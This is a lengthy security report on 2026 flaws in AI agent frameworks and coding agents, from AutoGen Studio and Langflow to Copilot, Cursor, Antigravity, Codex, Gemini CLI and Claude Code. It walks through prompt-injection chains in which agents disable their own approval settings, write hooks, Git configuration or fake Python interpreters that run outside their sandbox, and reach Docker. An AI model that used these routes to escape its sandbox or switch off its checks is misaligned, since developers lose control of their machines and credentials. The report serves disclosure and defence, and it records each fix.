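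The model in this attack does what the user asked. The attacker doesn't need it to believe the page or write any arguments, because the browser runs the script however the model interprets the text. An attacker may use prompt injection to bring the agent to the page, for example through a comment on a news site, but the attack also works if a user pastes in the link. A model that resisted every prompt injection would still have opened that link. Microsoft sells a filter that looks for injected prompts, and acknowledges in its post that the filter might catch an injection that steers the agent to the page but would not intercept the script.

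Microsoft's explanation of how the script passed the origin check is not entirely convincing. Microsoft says that if a person opens a hostile site on the developer's computer, the check blocks the connection because the browser reports that site as the origin. It says the agent's browser passes because it runs on the developer's computer. But the person's browser runs there too, and a browser normally takes the origin from the page's address, regardless of which computer the browser runs on. Microsoft calls the test "a controlled local proof of concept" and doesn't say which origin the agent's browser reported. The calculator did open, so the connection was accepted, but whether any page on the open internet could have done the same is less certain than the rest of the chain.

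The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, independently found the other two weaknesses in two early builds of AutoGen Studio that it downloaded: the MCP service took its command from the request and did not authenticate the caller.

Two pre-release versions of AutoGen Studio, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, contain the vulnerable service and are the only published versions known to be affected. Both are on PyPI, the Python Package Index, from which most developers install Python software. Microsoft wrote that the service had never appeared in a PyPI release, but the version it had inspected was the stable release, 0.4.2.2, which does not contain the service. Python's installer supplies a pre-release only to people who ask for one. Developers who built AutoGen Studio from its source code on GitHub after the service was added and before it was fixed were also exposed.

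The attack required one of these builds to be running on the same computer as an agent that could open web pages, and the attacker had to get that agent to open a particular page. Neither Microsoft nor The Hacker News reported any use of the chain outside a test.

According to the list of changes copied by Morph, the maintainers fixed the source code on March 11, three months before Microsoft's post. AutoGen Studio no longer takes the command from the connection's address. Instead, a separate request stores the command on the server under a random identifier, and the service rejects identifiers it doesn't recognise. MCP requests now also go through the ordinary login check, but this helps only if the developer has turned logins on, because the setting can be "none".

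In June this fix had not yet reached PyPI, where both vulnerable pre-releases were still available. The Hacker News advised people using them to get the fixed code from GitHub. Going back to the stable version would also remove the service, but users would lose the MCP support that probably drew them to the pre-release.

Microsoft expects other software to make the same mistake about localhost, and a later case supports this. In August 2026, SC Media's *Paperclip authorization bug exploited, leads to control plane takeover* described flaws that the security company Oasis had found in Paperclip, a platform for managing agents. In local mode, Paperclip treated every request to localhost as coming from an administrator. A hostile web page could send such requests through the developer's browser using DNS rebinding, which makes a browser treat an outside site and a local service as the same site.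 The attacker could then import a malicious agent configuration and run commands on the developer's machine.

The Paperclip attack involved no browsing agent and no prompt injection, so trusting local callers was already unsafe when people did all the browsing. A browsing agent increases the risk because it may open dozens of unfamiliar pages in an afternoon while nobody watches. Microsoft advises running such an agent under a separate account, or in its own container or virtual machine, and requiring a login even for services that only the local computer can reach.

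### Langflow, LangGraph and LangChain-core: flaws that mostly need no model

Other agent frameworks had flaws in 2026 that would be familiar to people who maintain web servers. LangChain-core is the base library of LangChain. LangGraph builds on it to make agents that record their progress between steps, and Langflow lets people assemble agents on screen from ready-made blocks. In March, The Hacker News (2026) reported three flaws in LangChain-core and LangGraph, which the security company Cyera had described together. Two of the three have CVE numbers from 2025, and Cyata had already published details of one of those in December.

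| Flaw | Where it was | What an attacker could get | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-34070 | LangChain-core's older functions for loading prompts | Certain files on the host | 1.2.22 |
| CVE-2025-68664 | LangChain-core's handling of saved objects | API keys and other secrets | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2025-67644 | LangGraph's storage of progress in an SQLite database | Contents of the database, such as conversation histories | 3.0.1 of the SQLite component |

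The first is path traversal, the same type of weakness as in Semantic Kernel's file transfer. An application is exposed if it lets users influence the configuration files from which it loads prompts. The attacker supplies a configuration that points to the wrong file, and no model is involved. According to the advisory reproduced by DepScope, the functions open only certain file types, such as plain text and JSON, so an attacker could not read everything on the disk.

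The LangGraph flaw is SQL injection, in which a program treats part of a user's input as a database command. Briefly's *LangChain, LangGraph Flaws Expose Files, Secrets, Databases in Widely Used AI Frameworks* says that it let an attacker run any query on the database. VentureBeat's *7,000 Langflow servers are under attack* explains that an attacker could also execute code by combining it with CVE-2026-28277, a flaw in how LangGraph turns stored data back into working objects. Updating the SQLite component should close this route, because it begins with the SQL injection.

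Only CVE-2025-68664 has a reported connection with prompt injection. It too is a flaw in deserialisation, the process of turning stored data back into objects. An attacker could supply data in a form that LangChain mistook for one of its own saved objects, and LangChain would reveal secrets while rebuilding it. The Hacker News says that attackers could extract secrets this way through prompt injection, since a model's output is one way for their data to reach the application.

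Langflow is the only framework in this group with confirmed attacks. Attackers began exploiting its flaw CVE-2026-33017 (severity score 9.3) within about 20 hours of disclosure, according to VPN Central's *LangChain and LangGraph flaws can expose files, secrets, and chat data*. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws on March 25. VPN Central notes that this is not evidence of attacks on LangChain.

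Attackers later exploited two more Langflow flaws. The Executive Brief's *Langflow, LangGraph, LangChain get exploited via basic bugs, not “AI risk”* reports that MuddyWater, a hacking group backed by the Iranian state, used CVE-2025-34291, which CISA added to its catalogue in May. Langflow fixed the other flaw, CVE-2026-5027, in version 1.9.0 on April 15. Attacks on it started in June, and the security company VulnCheck recorded them on June 8 after its sensors detected the first.

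The Executive Brief attributes these attacks to basic bugs rather than "AI risk", which fits the evidence so far. A vulnerable server on the internet behaves the same way each time, so an attacker can search for such servers and try them all. An attack on MS-Agent or CrewAI works only if somebody's agent reads the planted text and the model follows it.

The difference in the record may also partly reflect how people look for attacks. A sensor that poses as a Langflow server can detect a hostile request, but not a sentence in a document given to an agent on a laptop. The absence of reported attacks on MS-Agent, CrewAI and AutoGen Studio is therefore weaker evidence that none occurred than it would be for a public server. The evidence for Langflow is clear enough to use in planning. Its operators had less than a day to respond to the flaw disclosed in March, and almost two months to install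 the April fix before attacks on that flaw began.

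## Copilot, Cursor and Antigravity: coding tools whose settings and search function could start programs

Developers install coding agents on the machines where they keep their source code and passwords. GitHub Copilot works inside editors such as Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), while Cursor and Google's Antigravity are editors with an agent built in. In 2025, researchers showed that injected text could make Copilot and Cursor run an attacker's program by changing settings files. In 2026, Pillar Security disclosed that Antigravity's file search could also start a program.

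### Why a settings file can amount to a program

A coding agent in an editor usually has the same access to the computer as the developer. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that such agents can run commands and make network requests from the developer's workstation. If an agent isn't isolated, an attacker who hijacks it could steal passwords, source code and personal files, then use any stolen credentials to reach other systems.

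Most coding tools therefore ask for approval before the agent runs a command. They restrict edits to files in the open project less, because editing is the agent's job and the developer can undo a bad edit. But Docker's *Workspace trust* lists files other than source code that an agent can change in a project folder, including build files, Git hooks and editor configuration. A build file contains the commands that turn source code into a finished program. A Git hook is a script that the version-control system Git runs automatically on certain events, such as a developer saving a set of changes.

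Many editor settings, such as those for colours, are harmless, but some name a program for the editor to start. For example, a developer who wants the agent to read Slack messages adds an MCP server to a configuration file, and the entry includes the command that starts the server. An agent that can edit this file can in effect run commands, even if it has to ask before using the terminal. Other settings control what the agent may do without asking.

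VS Code already had some protection against hostile settings. Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* describes a feature that lets developers decide whether the editor may run code from a project folder without their explicit approval. This helps when someone downloads a suspicious project, but much less when an agent adds a hostile setting to the developer's own trusted project because of something it read elsewhere.

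### Copilot could switch off its own approval prompts

*GitHub Copilot*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, describes how he found CVE-2025-53773. The attacker's text can reach the model through a source code file, a web page, a tool's output or a GitHub issue, which is a public bug report or request attached to a project. If the model follows the text, it calls Copilot's editing tool, which could create and change files in the project without approval.

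One of those files could hold an experimental setting, available in the ordinary version of VS Code, that turned off every confirmation. When the agent added the setting, VS Code applied it immediately, and the agent could then run terminal commands without asking. Rehberger used this to open the calculator on Windows and macOS, and to make Copilot download malware that connected the computer to a remote control server.

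The design fault was that the agent could edit the file containing its own restrictions. Letting an agent edit project files without approval is reasonable, and so is letting experienced users turn off confirmations. Together, these features let an attacker use the agent's edit access to turn off confirmations and then run anything under the developer's account.

A GitHub researcher had found a related route while assessing Copilot. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections*, published on August 25, 2025, explains that VS Code saved each edit to disk before the developer chose whether to keep or undo it. In the researcher's test, text in a GitHub issue made Copilot change the command for an MCP server in the user's settings. VS Code reloaded the settings and ran the new command, which opened the calculator before he could review the edit. GitHub says VS Code saved edits immediately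 by design, because the agent changes several files step by step.

The same assessment found a flaw in the tool that fetches web pages. The tool skipped confirmation for trusted sites, but it identified them with a regular expression, much as MS-Agent's filter identified dangerous commands. The expression also matched some hostile addresses. The researcher used the flaw to send a GitHub login token to an outside server. VS Code now asks before fetching from a new address.

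He found that a tool's output could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the most resistant, but he could still trick it reliably. Those models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how often a current model would be misled. VS Code also set the models' temperature, which controls how much their answers vary, to zero. This is useful for programming but makes a successful injection easier to repeat.

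Rehberger also got the attack to work several times with instructions hidden in invisible Unicode characters, but he describes that version as unreliable. Models often refused it, and VS Code typically showed a warning about the characters.

Rehberger reported the flaw on June 29, 2025. Microsoft confirmed it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. Markus Vervier of Persistent Security also reported the flaw, and Ari Marzuk seems to have found it in parallel. That several people found it independently suggests it was not especially hard to find. CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw on August 13.

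MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), published on August 12, lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected and gives 17.14.12 as the first fixed version. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, a separate product, so the official record could mislead someone checking whether they have the fix.

Rehberger wrote that Microsoft's August security update had fixed the flaw. Broader protection for VS Code came later. GitHub said in its August 25 post that the agent could no longer edit files outside the project, but that confirmation for edits to configuration files was still only in the preview edition. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) lists that confirmation as new in the September 11 regular release.

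### Cursor started new servers before the developer could object

Aim Labs, the research group of Aim Security, found a shorter route to code execution in Cursor and named it CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135). It needed only a single edit, whereas the Copilot attack had to change a rule and then run a command.

*When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes a developer who has connected Cursor to Slack through an MCP server. An attacker posts a message in a public Slack channel, and the developer later asks Cursor to summarise their messages. The attacker's message prompts the model to "improve" the MCP configuration by adding another server. Cursor started any new server in that file as soon as the entry was saved to disk, even if the developer then rejected the edit. In Abu's demonstration, the new server's command only created an empty file, but it ran with the developer's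 permissions. The attacker's text could also have come through an issue tracker or a customer support inbox.

MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025) explains the flaw differently. According to this record, Cursor required approval to edit an existing configuration file but not to create one, so an attacker could target a project that had no MCP configuration yet. Abu's example involved the developer's personal configuration file, which presumably already existed because the Slack server was in it, and in his account the developer's decision came too late.

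Both explanations can be right, and each needs a separate fix. Cursor needed to get the user's approval before creating a sensitive file as well as before editing one, because the editor reads a new settings file as soon as it appears. It also needed to wait for the user's answer before any change took effect.

Cursor's advisory, quoted by SecurityWeek, treats prompt injection as a separate vulnerability that an attacker would have to combine with this one. Cursor could repair only the part of the attack where its software decided to start a new server.

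Aim Labs reported the flaw on July 7, 2025, and Cursor merged a patch the next day. The patch reached users in version 1.3, released on July 29 according to The Hacker News (2025). But MITRE's record, published on August 5, lists 1.3.9 as the first fixed version, which is the safer assumption. CISA knew of no exploitation as of August 5.

The severity scores are 8.6 for Cursor and 7.8 for Copilot, but the gap does not mean much because the scorers seem to have described similar attacks differently. Cursor's record describes a network attack that needs no user action, while Copilot's describes a local attack that does. In practice, both can start with text planted by a remote attacker and a developer who asks the agent an ordinary question.

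Abu argues that runtime guardrails, which monitor an agent as it works, remain essential even after the patch. Aim Security sells such guardrails. They might catch an attack nobody has anticipated, but Cursor fixed this flaw without them.

### Protecting the files proved harder than listing them

An editor can ask before changing sensitive files only if it can identify them. Rehberger told Microsoft about several other sensitive files, including the one that defines a project's automated tasks. He also pointed out that developers often use more than one agent in the same project. An agent that can't loosen its own restrictions might still be able to loosen another agent's by changing that agent's settings, which are in the same folder.

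Cursor had a related flaw in versions 1.2.4 and earlier. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), after a developer approved a harmless MCP server, an attacker could replace its command without triggering a new warning. The attacker needed write access to the shared repository or to the file on the developer's machine. Approval gives little protection against this attack unless it applies only to the exact command the developer saw.

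Like Semantic Kernel's blocklist, Cursor's check for protected files missed another way of writing what it was meant to catch. The check distinguished between capital and small letters in file names, but some file systems treat them as the same. According to the *Technical Advisory* from Geordie AI, a security vendor, an injected prompt could therefore change a protected file and gain code execution on those systems. The flaw, CVE-2025-59944, became public on October 3, 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.7.

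VS Code's new protection for sensitive files also had gaps. In November 2025, Microsoft published a record of CVE-2025-62453, which let an attacker bypass it. Later that month, a researcher said in a post reproduced by the security company Intruder that he had got past the original Copilot fix, and that Microsoft had now fixed the problem, listed as CVE-2025-64660. According to Microsoft's record of that flaw, the attacker would place a malicious file in a repository, and the user would then have to trust the file and ask Copilot for help.

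Researchers have also found ways around the approval prompts in several products. Visual Studio Code's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns that a terminal command or another tool may still change a file even if the editor asks before sensitive edits to it, and that modes that approve actions automatically can bypass the check. Cursor also now requires approval for changes to configuration files, but its documentation calls the modes that let commands run without a prompt "best-effort guardrails".

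It would be safer for the operating system to stop the agent's whole process from writing to those files, whichever tool the agent uses. A sandbox can do this if its rules cover every file that matters. But in the July 2026 escapes from Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, programs outside the sandbox ran files that agents had written inside it.

Some files influence an agent without starting a program. A planted AGENTS.md file, for example, gives a coding agent standing instructions for a project, and an agent's memory files can have a similar effect. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Cisco found a flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code, since patched, that let malicious software alter the agent's memory and the developer's shell settings. The changes affected every project and persisted after rebooting. The attack began with a compromised software package, so an attacker could gain lasting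 influence over the model without getting it to follow planted text.

### Antigravity mistook a search term for an option

Antigravity's flaw was in the tool its agent used to find files by name, which most people would expect to be harmless. The model supplied a search term, and Antigravity passed it to `fd`, a separate search utility. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how Lisichkin and his colleagues at Pillar Security used this search to run programs.

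Utilities like `fd` receive options and data on the same command line. By convention, anything that begins with a hyphen is an option, which changes how the utility works, and most other text is data. If a developer asks the agent to find files whose names begin with "-draft" and the agent passes that text on unchanged, `fd` parses it as a set of options instead of searching for the name. The developer gets an error or a strange result.

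An attacker could exploit the same confusion, because one of `fd`'s options starts another program and gives it the files `fd` has found. The option is useful for processing every search result, but Antigravity's search tool didn't need it. An attacker who had misled the model could turn it on by choosing the search term.

The attacker could not fit a complete command into the search term, because `fd` would not split the term into separate words. But Antigravity let the agent create files in the project, so the attacker could have the agent write a script first and then use the search to run it. Creating files and searching were both ordinary parts of the agent's work. In Pillar's test, the search opened the calculator.

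Programmers call this type of fault argument injection. In the more familiar kind of command injection, a shell treats part of the input as a new command. Programmers can prevent that by passing each piece of input to the utility as a single unit, without involving a shell. This does not prevent argument injection, because the utility still treats a unit that starts with a hyphen as a command-line option. Lisichkin's observation about the spaces suggests that Antigravity may already have been passing the search term as one unit.

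The standard fix is to separate options from data. Many utilities accept a marker, two hyphens on their own (`--`), that means "no more options after this". If Antigravity puts the marker before the search term, `fd` looks for files named "-draft", and the attacker's option becomes a search that finds nothing. Lisichkin names two root causes, the missing marker and the fact that Antigravity accepted any text as a search term without checking it.

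The marker seems the better of the two repairs because it accepts every file name and removes the ambiguity, whereas a strict check on the text would reject real files with unusual names. But the marker works only if the utility supports it, and a programmer has to remember to add it each time a tool passes the model's text to another program. Antigravity could avoid the issue by running the search in its own code instead of calling a separate utility, just as Semantic Kernel could have compared city names directly.

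### The search ran before the security mode applied

Antigravity had a strict setting, which Lisichkin calls Secure Mode and The Hacker News calls Strict Mode. It should have contained the damage by limiting network access, preventing the agent from writing outside the project folder and running commands in a sandbox.

The restrictions applied to shell commands, but Antigravity classified file search as a native tool, one built into the agent, and ran native tools before evaluating the restrictions. The search tool then started `fd`, and `fd` started the attacker's program, both outside the sandbox. Pillar confirmed this with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off, the most restrictive configuration.

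This second fault is more general than the missing marker. Antigravity decided whether to use the sandbox based on the type of tool the model called, but built-in functions can start programs too, just like shell commands. Adding the marker closes the route through `fd`, but a similar mistake in another native tool could open a new one. Lisichkin therefore recommends isolating execution rather than relying only on sanitizing input. Pillar sells AI security products, but editor makers can follow this advice without buying them.

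The evidence is strongest for what happens after the model makes the tool call. Pillar's published test gave the agent its instructions directly. Lisichkin says comments hidden in a downloaded source file could trigger the same behaviour. This is plausible given the Copilot and Cursor cases, but he shows no test of it and gives no success rate.

Pillar reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, according to its timeline, although CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* gives the date in that timeline as January 6. Google acknowledged the report the day it arrived, accepted it on January 24, marked the flaw as fixed on February 28 and awarded a bounty on March 26. Pillar published its account on April 20.

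Google paid a bounty for the search flaw, although it had treated some similar attacks differently. In November 2025, when Antigravity was new, Google publicly listed code execution through prompt injection in its browser agent as a known issue, which according to Willison made reports of it ineligible for rewards. The search flaw may have qualified because it was a specific programming mistake that defeated a security mode, and Google could fix it without first making the model resistant to injection.

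Google also inherited some of Antigravity's problems. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Antigravity was based on Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities to Windsurf in May 2025 and found them still present when Google released Antigravity.

Pillar doesn't say what Google changed in February. Google may have separated the search term from the options, checked the term, moved the search into the sandbox, or combined these. The fix would protect users from a similar mistake in another tool only if it moved native tools in general into the sandbox.

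## Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity: files written in the sandbox and run outside it

Even if Google had moved every Antigravity tool into the sandbox, an attacker might still have reached the host. A coding agent needs to write files in the project folder, and other programs on the same computer sometimes run the files they find there. In July 2026, Pillar Security published seven findings about Cursor, Antigravity and two terminal-based agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In most of them, the agent followed the sandbox's rules, but a program outside the sandbox ran the attacker's code.

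### What the sandbox covers

Coding agents on a Mac nearly always use Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, explains that the coding tool gives Seatbelt a list of rules, called a profile, when it starts a process. The operating system then refuses any request the profile forbids. The process still runs on the developer's computer and shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other process there.

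The profiles for Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI are allowlists, while Antigravity's is a blocklist. Lisichkin admits that an allowlist is a nuisance to write, because a developer can spend a week looking for the one system service they forgot to allow.

On Linux, Anthropic's Claude Code uses the sandboxing tool bubblewrap, which limits a process to certain folders and can make some of them read-only. Gemini CLI can also run the agent in a container. According to Plushcap's *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, a summary of a Cursor blog post, Cursor has a sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows and asks for approval mainly when a command needs the internet. The sandbox lets Cursor ask less often, which matters because people who have to approve every command tend to stop reading the prompts.

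These products have similar limits. The agent's commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders, and the developer can restrict their network access. Reading is often less restricted. In *One Docker socket to rule them all*, Lisichkin (2026) reports that the Mac sandboxes of Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let the agent read any file and start any program already on the machine.

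### Seven findings and four failure modes

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) sort Pillar's seven findings into four failure modes: incomplete blocklists, commands trusted by name, privileged services outside the sandbox, and project configuration that is effectively code. Pillar sells security products, so it has a reason to cast doubt on the built-in sandboxes. But Cursor and OpenAI fixed several of the flaws, and public records describe most of those fixes, so the evidence doesn't rest on Pillar alone.

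Lisichkin found that Antigravity's blocklist, its Seatbelt profile, did not cover some operating system features that let an agent start a program outside the sandbox. Semantic Kernel's developers had the same difficulty writing a complete blocklist for a single line of Python, and an operating system has far more features to cover.

Codex CLI had a list of supposedly harmless commands that it recognized by name and ran outside the sandbox without approval. One was `git show`, which displays a saved change. Fogel (2026) explains in *GitPwned* that an option lets this command write to a file, so an attacker could replace the project's Git configuration. The next time the developer compared versions of their code, Git would read the new configuration and start the attacker's program. In Fogel's demonstration, Codex asked for approval before running a download command but not before running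 `git show`. Antigravity's file search had a related flaw, because it also didn't check what an option could make a harmless utility do.

The people who first checked Fogel's report for OpenAI could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel sent them a video of the model complying. OpenAI then accepted the report, gave the flaw a severity score of 8.6 and released a fix in version 0.95.0 on February 4, 2026, four weeks after Fogel reported it. According to *WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of the security company Mend.io, Codex now inspects the arguments of Git commands and requires approval for any command that does more than read data. The entry lists several other Git options that had caused the same problem.

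The privileged service was Docker, which does its work through a background service with administrator rights. The command that developers type only passes requests to that service. Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control the service, because it can give a container access to any folder on the host. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026), which describes a similar hole in another sandboxing tool, calls this risk a classic of container security.

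The sandboxes in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI restricted the agent but not Docker, so an agent that could reach Docker could have it open the user's home folder. Lisichkin showed this on all three. The attack worked only if Docker Desktop was installed and the agent's network access was turned on.

The remaining four findings involve project configuration, and three of them are in Cursor.

### How a permitted file becomes a program on the host

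Python projects often contain a virtual environment, a folder with the project's own Python interpreter and libraries. An editor needs to know which version of Python each environment uses. Cursor comes with Microsoft's Python extension, which finds out by starting the interpreter and asking it. Lisichkin (2026), in *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it*, describes how this could lead to code execution on the host:

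1. The agent reads an attacker's text, for example in a README, and the model follows it.
2. The agent replaces the project's Python interpreter with a program that the attacker has written. The sandbox permits this because the file is in the project folder.
3. The agent's command finishes without having changed anything outside the project.
4. The Python extension finds the replacement and starts it to learn its version. The extension runs outside the sandbox with the developer's permissions, so the attacker's program does too.

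Stopping the agent from writing to folders with the usual names for virtual environments would not work, because the extension recognises an environment by the files in it. Lisichkin's test succeeded from folders named "data_cache" and "build_output". He suggests either turning off the automatic search or protecting the files that mark a folder as an environment. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 3.1.2, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73217* (2026).

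Cursor's protection for Git had a similar flaw involving names. A project's Git configuration can name programs for Git to run, so Cursor blocked the agent from writing to the usual configuration file. But Cohen (2026) points out in *Git directories do not have to be called .git* that Git lets a project keep its configuration in a folder with a different name. Cursor's rule did not cover other names, so the agent could create a new repository with a hostile configuration inside the project. Cursor's Git extension would then detect the repository and run Git to check its status, and Git would start the attacker's program. Cursor fixed this in version 3.0.0.

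Cursor had already fixed a similar flaw. CVELogic's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026) describes how an agent could write Git hooks that later ran outside the sandbox, and lists 2.5 as the first fixed version. PolicyLayer's *Cursor Sandbox Escape via Git Hooks* says the fix restricted writes to Git's usual configuration paths. The rule Cohen bypassed may have been part of that fix.

### A fixed case: Cursor ran hooks written for Claude Code

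CVE-2026-48124, the most fully documented of the seven findings, also involved hooks. A coding agent's hooks work like Git's, but they run at moments such as the start of a session or the end of the agent's turn. A team might use one to run its tests whenever the agent finishes. Claude Code reads hooks from settings files in the project, and Cursor supported the same format.

The attacker's text can enter through a README, a setup guide or a project note. If the model follows it, the agent writes a settings file containing a hook (Cohen, 2026, *The hook was already in the workspace*). The sandbox permits this write because the file is in the project. When the agent's turn ends, Cursor's hook engine reads the file and runs the command on the host without asking for approval. In Cohen's test, the command opened the calculator.

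Cursor's design fault was treating the file as ordinary project data even though it could contain commands. Cohen thinks support for another product's format is easy to overlook because developers concentrate on protecting their own product's configuration. By contrast, Claude Code's own Linux sandbox explicitly protected the file from changes by the agent, according to Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*.

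The hook's command ran outside the sandbox under the developer's account, so it could read private files or install other software. The file also stayed in the project, so the command could run again after later turns.

NVD's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, confirms that this is the same flaw and that Cursor fixed it in version 3.0.0. The entry lists every earlier version as affected and rates the flaw's severity at 8.5. Cohen lists only version 2.4.37, presumably because he tested that one. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026), CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw and did not think attackers could automate the attack.

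Cursor released the fix in version 3.0 on April 2, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026). The record appeared on June 15, so developers who update promptly had the fix more than ten weeks before the flaw became public.

Neither Cohen nor NVD describes what Cursor changed. Cohen proposes two fixes. Cursor could ask for approval before running a hook from the project, showing the command and the file it came from. Cohen considers the second fix stronger, which is to run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands. The sandbox would still limit the damage if a developer approved a hook without reading it, though a hook that legitimately needs something outside the project would require an exception.

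### How the vendors responded

Because the Docker finding affects three products, the seven findings amount to nine separate cases.

| Product | Fault class | Vendor's response | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Hook configuration run outside the sandbox | Accepted, CVE-2026-48124 | 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Project's Python interpreter run by an extension | Accepted, CVE-2026-73217 | 3.1.2 |
| Cursor | Git configuration protected only under its usual name | Accepted | 3.0.0 |
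| Cursor | Privileged local service | Accepted, CVE-2026-73218 | 3.0.0 |
| Codex CLI | Command trusted by name | Accepted, bounty paid | 0.95.0 |
| Codex CLI | Privileged local service | Bounty paid, but classed as informational | None reported |
| Gemini CLI | Privileged local service | Called a documented risk | None reported |
| Antigravity | Blocklist in the sandbox profile | Called valid, but downgraded | None reported |
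| Antigravity | Project configuration treated as data | Called valid, but downgraded | None reported |

Vendors fixed five of the nine findings. Cohen and colleagues list the Docker finding as fixed in their overview, but Lisichkin makes clear that only Cursor fixed it. Cursor users need version 3.1.2 or later, because 3.0.0 still had the flaw involving Python interpreters.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) shows that the Docker flaw in Cursor received its CVE number on August 11, three weeks after Pillar's posts. According to the record, the developer must also have the Dev Containers command-line tool installed, a condition Lisichkin does not mention.

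OpenAI agreed that Codex should not have let the agent write outside the project through Docker. But it considered the problem dependent on configuration, because Codex's current permissions block services like Docker unless the developer explicitly allows them. Lisichkin's test needed only general network access, so OpenAI may have been describing newer permissions than the ones he tested. If the default works as OpenAI describes, the problem poses little risk to most users.

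The Gemini CLI team told Lisichkin that its documentation already explained the risk. This is a weaker answer, because a developer who turns on a sandbox probably expects it to protect their home folder, and many won't read about the exception.

### Was Google right to call the Antigravity flaws hard to exploit?

Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity. It reasoned that an attacker would need social engineering or a developer who trusted a repository containing planted instructions. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, citing the news site Neowin, says Google did not patch either flaw.

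Google has a reasonable case on the Seatbelt profile because the attack works only if the developer has turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and has let Antigravity run every command without asking. The terminal sandbox must also be on. Lisichkin replies that people choose automatic approval once they are tired of clicking, and that the sandbox makes them feel safe doing so. That is probably true of some developers, but the argument doesn't apply to anyone who left Secure Mode on.

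The other flaw is harder to dismiss because it works with Secure Mode on. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a project configuration file that the agent is allowed to write and the editor later acts on. The attack takes effect only after the developer restarts Antigravity and reopens the project. This is a minor obstacle, since developers restart their editors anyway and the planted text can make the agent suggest a restart.

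Google also gives too much weight to how hard it is to mislead the model. A sandbox is there for when the model has already been misled, and coding agents routinely read unfamiliar repositories. Google had already patched Antigravity's file-search flaw in February, although SecurityWeek reports that it too could be triggered through indirect prompt injection. The conditions may justify a lower priority, especially for the Seatbelt flaw, but Google should still fix the hole in Secure Mode.

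### A second team found the same pattern

Kalendarov and colleagues at the security company Cymulate published similar research on April 7, 2026, three months before Pillar. They examined Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI and found that in all three, code in the sandbox could change files that the tool later trusted on the host. They call this class of flaw "Configuration-Based Sandbox Escape". Cymulate also has a commercial interest in the subject, since its customers can run simulations of these attacks.

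The flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-25725, affected Linux. The sandbox made the project's main settings file read-only, but only if the file already existed when the sandbox started. Most projects don't have one, so an attacker's code could create it and add a hook, which would run on the host the next time the developer started Claude Code. Cursor's protection of its MCP configuration had the same flaw in 2025.

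Kalendarov and colleagues reported the flaw on January 5, and Anthropic deployed a fix on January 21 in version 2.1.2. The researchers recommend protecting the settings file whether or not it exists, or making the whole folder read-only.

The researchers found two classes of flaw in Gemini CLI. Its container had access to sensitive files on the host, including configuration that Gemini CLI later loaded, and on Windows the tool looked for another program in an unsafe way. Google acknowledged the report on January 7 but had neither fixed the flaws nor announced a decision when they published 90 days later.

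OpenAI closed the Codex report as informational after eight days. It said that prompt injection was out of scope and that changing the configuration file required the user's approval. The researchers replied that prompt injection was only one way to deliver the attack, and that their video showed Codex making the change without approval. OpenAI did not respond. OpenAI's first argument has the same weakness as Google's argument about Antigravity, and the video, as the researchers describe it, contradicts the second.

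The handling of a few reports is weak evidence for Kalendarov and colleagues' conclusion that Anthropic has a fundamentally different attitude to security from Google and OpenAI. OpenAI paid Fogel a bounty for his report and fixed the flaw in four weeks. The difference in how it handled the two Codex reports may have more to do with what its bounty programme covers.

Both teams found that an agent can write something the sandbox permits, which a program on the host later trusts. Most of each team's findings did not need a flaw in the container software. The teams found different examples in the products they both examined, which suggests that neither list is complete. Hooks in Claude Code's format caused problems in both Claude Code and Cursor.

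A container separates the agent from the host more thoroughly than a Seatbelt profile does. Cymulate's work on Gemini CLI shows, more clearly than Pillar's Mac tests, that this separation didn't help when the container shared configuration with the host. A virtual machine would have the same gap if a program on the host acted on files from inside it.

### Whether "escape" is the right word

Pillar is inconsistent about whether these flaws are sandbox escapes. It named its series after sandbox escapes, yet Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* reports that the researchers see a problem of trust rather than a classic escape. Lisichkin writes of the second Antigravity flaw that "The sandbox did its job on the agent," but Cohen argues that the hook flaw was a sandbox escape because the command should have gone through the same approval and restrictions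 as any other.

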